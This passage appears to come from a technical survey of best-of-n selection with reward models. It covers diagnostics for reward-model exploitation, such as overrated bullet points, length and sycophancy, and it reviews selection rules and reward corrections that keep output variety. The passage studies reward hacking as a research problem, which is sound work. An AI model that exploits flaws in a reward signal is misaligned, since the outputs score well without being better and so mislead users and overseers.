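Quality at each pool size should be measured with something that was not used for selection, such as a program that checks answers or blind human ratings. A decline in quality points toward exploitation, but a rise does not rule it out, since a reward model may correctly reject false answers while also overrating bullets. If responses with bullets are worse than responses without them at the same score, the reward model overrates bullets, although noise in the scores can hide a small bias. The quality estimates can also be used to choose n. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* gives a rule that returns to n = 1 when the data does not support an improvement. Such a rule would not detect arbitrary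 choice, because quality stays level.

Editing a response so that only the template changes gives the most direct estimate of b and v. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, because rewriting can polish a text in ways that affect its score. Removing a feature cleanly seems harder than adding it. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded plain rewrites at 9.4 out of 10 for adding an attribute but 8.0 for removing one. A method guided by evidence about where the attribute appears in the text raised the removal grade to 9.3.

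*DynaCF* (2026) gives rules for such edits. To test length, it cuts redundant text but keeps the main answer. To test format, it normalizes headings, lists, emphasis and spacing. It discards edits that share too few words with the original, with stricter limits for math and code, where a small change can make a correct answer wrong. Word overlap would be a bad safeguard for edits to stance, since changing "should" to "should not" leaves nearly every word in place. Switching an opinion also requires replacing the arguments for it. A better test of stance is to have people compare separately written answers whose arguments are equally strong.

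Scoring the same pools with another reward model shows whether only one model prefers the template. If the template disappears from the winners, the original preference was probably an error or a tie-break. If it remains, the template may be good, or the two models may share a bias. Shared bias is a real risk because developers often train reward models on the same data. All four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were trained on one dataset. Language-model judges may not avoid this problem, since they chose the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

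The last measurement is diversity above a fixed quality bar. It compares the diversity of the winners with that of an equally large sample of the base policy's responses that pass the bar. The bar has to stay the same at every n, and it should be based on a quality measure other than the proxy reward. A low bar biases the comparison against selection, because it admits mediocre responses that vary in ways nobody values. Matching each winner with an unselected response of about the same quality avoids this problem. If the winners are still less varied than their matches, better quality does not explain the remaining loss.

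| Measurement | Exploitation | Better answers | Arbitrary choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent quality as n rises | Gains less than accurate scores would bring, and may fall | Rises | Unaffected by the template |
| Responses with equal scores | Those with the template are worse | Those with the template are at least as good | No clear difference |
| Edits to the template alone | Reward changes more than quality | Reward and quality change together | Reward changes slightly, quality does not |
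| Another reward model, same pools | Template fades unless the bias is shared | Template remains | A different favorite may appear |
| Comparison with equally good unselected responses | Winners less varied | Winners about as varied | Winners less varied |

In a hypothetical result for the question about the voting age, half of the base policy's answers say yes, compared with 95 percent of the winners at n = 1,000. The average blind rating rises from 3.2 to 4.0 out of 5, so selection has improved the answers. But only half of the unselected answers rated about 4.0 say yes, and another reward model picks mostly "no" answers from the same pools. The agreement on "yes" is then arbitrary and has a different cause from the better ratings. If 95 percent of the unselected answers with that rating had said yes, quality would explain the agreement. If raters had rated the "yes" winners lower than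 "no" answers with equal reward model scores, exploitation would be the more likely explanation.

Some of this work can use the existing pools from Khalaf and colleagues, which contain 12,600 gold-scored responses per prompt, enough for twelve independent winners at n = 1,000. Selecting once by proxy score and once by gold score would show how much of the narrowing an accurate reward model would also cause. The gold model has slight preferences of its own, so the program should choose at random among responses with nearly equal gold scores. Otherwise those arbitrary preferences would affect the benchmark too, and the proxy would look better than it is.

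## Selection rules and reward corrections that keep variety

Changing the selection rule is another way to find out why winners are alike. If a different rule returns more varied answers that are just as good, best-of-n did not need to remove that variety. If quality drops as variety returns, losing some of that variety was necessary to get better answers. Possible tests include Khalaf and colleagues' tuning of n, rules that pick the winner differently, and *BiasReducer*, which removes the reward for length. Researchers designed most of these rules to prevent overoptimization, so they usually measured quality rather than variety.

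### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n, introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), draws n responses as usual but picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. If response i has score r_i, then

P(pick i) = exp(r_i/λ) / Σ exp(r_j/λ), summed over the pool.

The temperature λ applies to the scores, not to token sampling. As λ approaches zero, the probability of selecting the highest-scoring response approaches one, which gives ordinary best-of-n. As λ goes to infinity, every response in the pool becomes equally likely, so the outputs follow the base policy.

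With λ fixed, the distribution of winners approaches the RLHF target with β = λ as the pool grows, so it does not keep narrowing. If scores run from 0 to 1, the KL divergence between that target and soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. This bound is 0.09 nats at λ = 0.5 and n = 16, but it is still 5.5 nats at λ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, so it is of little use for sharper selection, where λ is small.

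*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) bounds the distance from the base policy by log(n / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−1/λ))), which never exceeds 1/λ. The largest possible weight in a pool is e^(1/λ) times the smallest, so selection can make no response more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as it was under the base policy. Min-entropy, a measure of variety, therefore falls by at most 1/λ for any pool size, or 2 nats at λ = 0.5.

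In the earlier example where bullets add one unit to the score, the bulleted share levels off at 23 percent when λ = 1, compared with 71 percent for best-of-1,000. But the median score of the selected responses is also lower, at 1.2 instead of 3.6, because soft selection keeps weak responses along with good ones.

Whether softer selection hurts quality depends on the reward model. Aminian and colleagues tested it on prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, using pools of up to 256 responses and a language-model judge. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n became less safe in large pools, and softer selection reduced the decline. Their theory favors ordinary best-of-n when the reward scores are accurate. The experiment measured harmlessness, so it suggests that softer selection limits exploitation of the reward model but doesn't show how much variety softer selection restores.

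They also converted each score to a percentile. This can reduce variety, because softening protects variety among equally good answers only if their scores stay close. In the earlier case where "Python" and "JavaScript" were equally common and scored 0.01 apart, soft selection from a large pool with λ = 0.1 matches the RLHF target and returns "Python" only slightly more often than "JavaScript". Percentiles widen the gap to 0.5, and soft selection then returns "Python" 99 percent of the time.

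### Staying close to the pool

Regularized best-of-n still returns one top-ranked response, but it changes the ranking. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, select the response with the highest value of

r(y) + w · (average similarity of y to the pool),

where similarity is the cosine between embeddings. Setting w to zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large w returns the most central response in the pool.

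The bonus keeps each winner close to what the base policy usually writes, but the winners can still lack variety. Suppose 60 percent of base responses recommend Python, 40 percent recommend JavaScript, and similarity depends only on the recommendation. Python almost certainly has the majority in a pool of 1,000, so selection with a large w returns Python nearly every time.

Jinnai and colleagues drew up to 128 responses per prompt and scored the selected responses with a separate reward model, Eurus. Their rule gave lower proxy scores than ordinary best-of-n but usually higher Eurus scores. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, ran 15 such comparisons, using five proxy reward models on three sets of prompts. The rule beat ordinary best-of-n between 49.0 and 62.2 percent of the time, and it helped mainly when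 the proxy scores were inaccurate. The largest gain came with a proxy whose rank correlation with Eurus was only 0.09, where even a random response beat best-of-n 52.7 percent of the time. With the most accurate proxy, the rule won 49.9 percent of the time on every set.

Ichihara and colleagues also tested a randomized rule that resembles soft best-of-n but multiplies each weight by the response's probability under the base policy. The pool already reflects those probabilities, so this counts them twice. Long responses can differ so much in probability that one of them gets nearly all the weight, and the rule then almost always picks it. This rule won between 1.4 and 42.3 percent of the time, and in 10 of the 15 comparisons it did worse than a random response.

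Another of their rules subtracts w divided by the response's length, which penalizes short answers. It won 49.9 to 54.8 percent of the time, but Eurus may also favor longer answers. All these win rates measure quality, so they don't show how the rules affect variety.

### Caution about unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, start from the idea that a reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those it learned from, which are more numerous in a large pool. Their method lowers the score of unfamiliar responses in four steps:

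1. Freeze the reward model and record its internal features, a vector T(y), for each of many ordinary responses from the base policy.
2. Train a small network to predict those features. Its prediction is P(y).
3. For each response in a new pool, compute the squared prediction error, |P(y) − T(y)|². The error should be small for familiar responses and large for unusual ones.
4. Return the response with the highest value of r(y) − c · |P(y) − T(y)|², where c sets the strength of the penalty.

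The researchers trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K math problems, then tested it on those problems and on two harder sets. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
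| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, which is good evidence that the reward model had been picking wrong answers because they were unusual. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar response worked best. The features also mattered, since accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent when the predictor imitated a random network instead of the reward model.

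However, the main experiments measured accuracy, and the method could easily make winners more alike. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct solution in the usual format from 976th to first. Favoring the usual format helps in arithmetic, but in fiction the same penalty would count against an unusual opening even if readers loved it. The method is therefore a useful test for exploitation, but if it restores quality, it hasn't necessarily restored variety.

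### Choosing among good answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which changes the examples used in DPO training to make outputs more varied. Ordinary DPO typically contrasts the highest-scoring response in a pool with the lowest. DivPO collects the responses whose scores lie within ρ percent of the top, measured as a share of the pool's score range, and uses the most distinctive of these as the good example. The bad example is the least distinctive response within ρ percent of the bottom. A response counts as distinctive if the model rarely writes it, its words are rare in the pool, or a language-model judge rates it as distinctive.

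One task asked for an invented person's first name, birthplace and occupation. Answers in the correct format received a reward of 1 and all others received 0, so all valid answers tied. The researchers sampled 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of valid answers.

| Model | Different values (average) | Valid format | Separate quality score |
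|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO, with fresh samples during training | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| DivPO, with fresh samples during training | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

DivPO produced about six times as many different values as DPO, with no loss of quality. DPO's loss of variety was therefore arbitrary, since the reward didn't favor any name over another. The comparison with the original model is less fair, because that model gave fewer than half as many valid answers and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats.

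In the writing tasks, greater variety came with lower quality scores. When the models listed five keywords for a story, DivPO at ρ = 30 was 74.6 percent more diverse than DPO but scored 6.4 percent lower on quality. The researchers then had a language model expand the keywords into one-paragraph stories. At ρ = 10, these contained 4 percent more different words than the DPO stories and scored 0.8 percent lower on quality. At ρ = 50, they contained 30 percent more and scored 6.7 percent lower. Quality was measured with the same reward model that had scored the training responses, so part of the drop may reflect that model's preferences.

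These results concern trained models, and the same rule can behave differently when it selects outputs from a pool. Suppose every pool for the missing-dog prompt contains the same five openings, and readers like the first three equally. The scores run from 3.0 to 8.1, so ρ = 10 puts the quality bar at about 7.6. The table shows the average number of times each rule would return each opening in 300 runs.

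| Opening | Score | Highest score | Most distinctive above the bar | Random above the bar | Soft best-of-n, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 8.1 | 300 | 0 | 100 | 105 |
| Mid-conversation | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| A letter | 7.9 | 0 | 300 | 100 | 86 |
| A weather report | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| A list of dog breeds | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Average score* | | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
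| *Effective number* | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

If the letter is the most distinctive good opening, the DivPO rule returns it every time, so every user would get a letter opening instead of a dawn opening. Training with fresh samples avoids this because once the model writes many letter openings, they stop being distinctive and the rule starts to favor something else.

Choosing at random among the openings that score above the threshold restores all three good ones. The average score falls by 0.1, but quality doesn't change because readers like the three equally. Soft best-of-n has a higher effective number of openings only because it sometimes returns one of the two weak ones.

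The quality bar still relies on the reward model. If that model underrated letters by a full point, they would fall below the bar and never appear. Choosing at random among the outputs above the bar therefore corrects an arbitrary preference among near ties, but not a large error in the scores.

### Several reward functions

A single reward function can't represent disagreement between people, because it always scores the same response in a pair higher. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a weighted collection of reward functions. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that score one higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

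Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer an argument for lowering the voting age and 40 percent prefer one against it. The calibration error for this pair is the squared difference between the share of annotators who prefer the argument for lowering it and the weighted share of reward functions that score that argument higher. A single reward function has an error of at least (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. Five equally weighted functions have an error of zero if three score the argument for lowering it higher and two score the argument against it higher.

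Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally hard in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small collection can be nearly calibrated. The number of reward functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. They train a separate policy for each reward function, and a system can then pick a policy at random for each request, according to its weight. A best-of-n system could likewise pick a reward function at random and return the candidate with the highest score under that function. If the two arguments were the only candidates, users would get them in a ratio of 60 to 40.

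With three or more answers, calibration no longer determines how varied the winners are. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair among answers A, B and C. If one reward function ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the two together match those splits, but B never wins. A collection with all six possible rankings also matches the splits, and each answer wins a third of the time.

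The researchers report that their collections had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function, and that the functions within each collection were diverse. These findings describe how the functions rank responses and don't directly measure the variety users receive. If every function overrated bullet points, selecting responses with a randomly chosen function would still return bullet points.

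### A more varied pool

Another approach is to vary the prompt before selection. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, generated 100 solutions to each programming problem in MBPP, with different additions to the prompt. Adding problem-solving instructions reduced the word-based similarity between solutions from 0.215 to 0.163 and raised the share of problems with at least one correct solution from 82.1 to 89.9 percent. Adding nonsense text left similarity almost unchanged and lowered that share to 81.6 percent. In a related test, ideas relevant to the question helped most, while unrelated ideas and exact repetition of the question did not help.

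This shows that the original pools lacked some useful solutions. But success only required at least one of the 100 solutions to be correct, whether or not a reward model would have chosen it, and similarity was measured across the pool rather than among the selected solutions.

A more varied pool could make winners more uniform. If adding an instruction to write a clearly organized answer raised the share of condolence letters with bullet points from 0.01 to 1 percent, the maximum share of winners with bullet points at n = 100 would rise from 1 to 63 percent. Using one instruction for every sample in a pool, and changing it between runs, would be safer because the reward model would then select the best letter in a given style instead of also selecting the style.

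### Scoring responses one at a time

A rule that scores each response separately can't take into account how similar the winners are to each other. In the missing-dog example, three dawn openings have a total score of 24.3, while a set with one of each good opening totals 24.0. Correcting the scores for length or unfamiliarity may change which opening ranks first, but three copies of that opening will still outscore any mixture. A bonus for originality has the same problem, as in the neon lighthouse example.

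Scoring the whole set can reverse the result. With a bonus of 0.5 for each different opening, the three dawns total 24.8 and the mixed set totals 25.5. Lanchantin and colleagues come closer to this by making a response's diversity score depend on the rest of its pool. Regularized best-of-n also compares each response with its pool, but it rewards similarity, so the comparison alone does not preserve variety.

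Even a good set score measures variety only among the responses it compares. Two people who ask the same question get separate pools, and the program that selects a winner from one pool normally has no access to the other pool. Keeping their answers different requires either random choice or a record of earlier winners. To prevent a house style, that record would also have to cover different prompts, because a list of past dog stories contains no evidence that recipes and condolence letters all use bullets.
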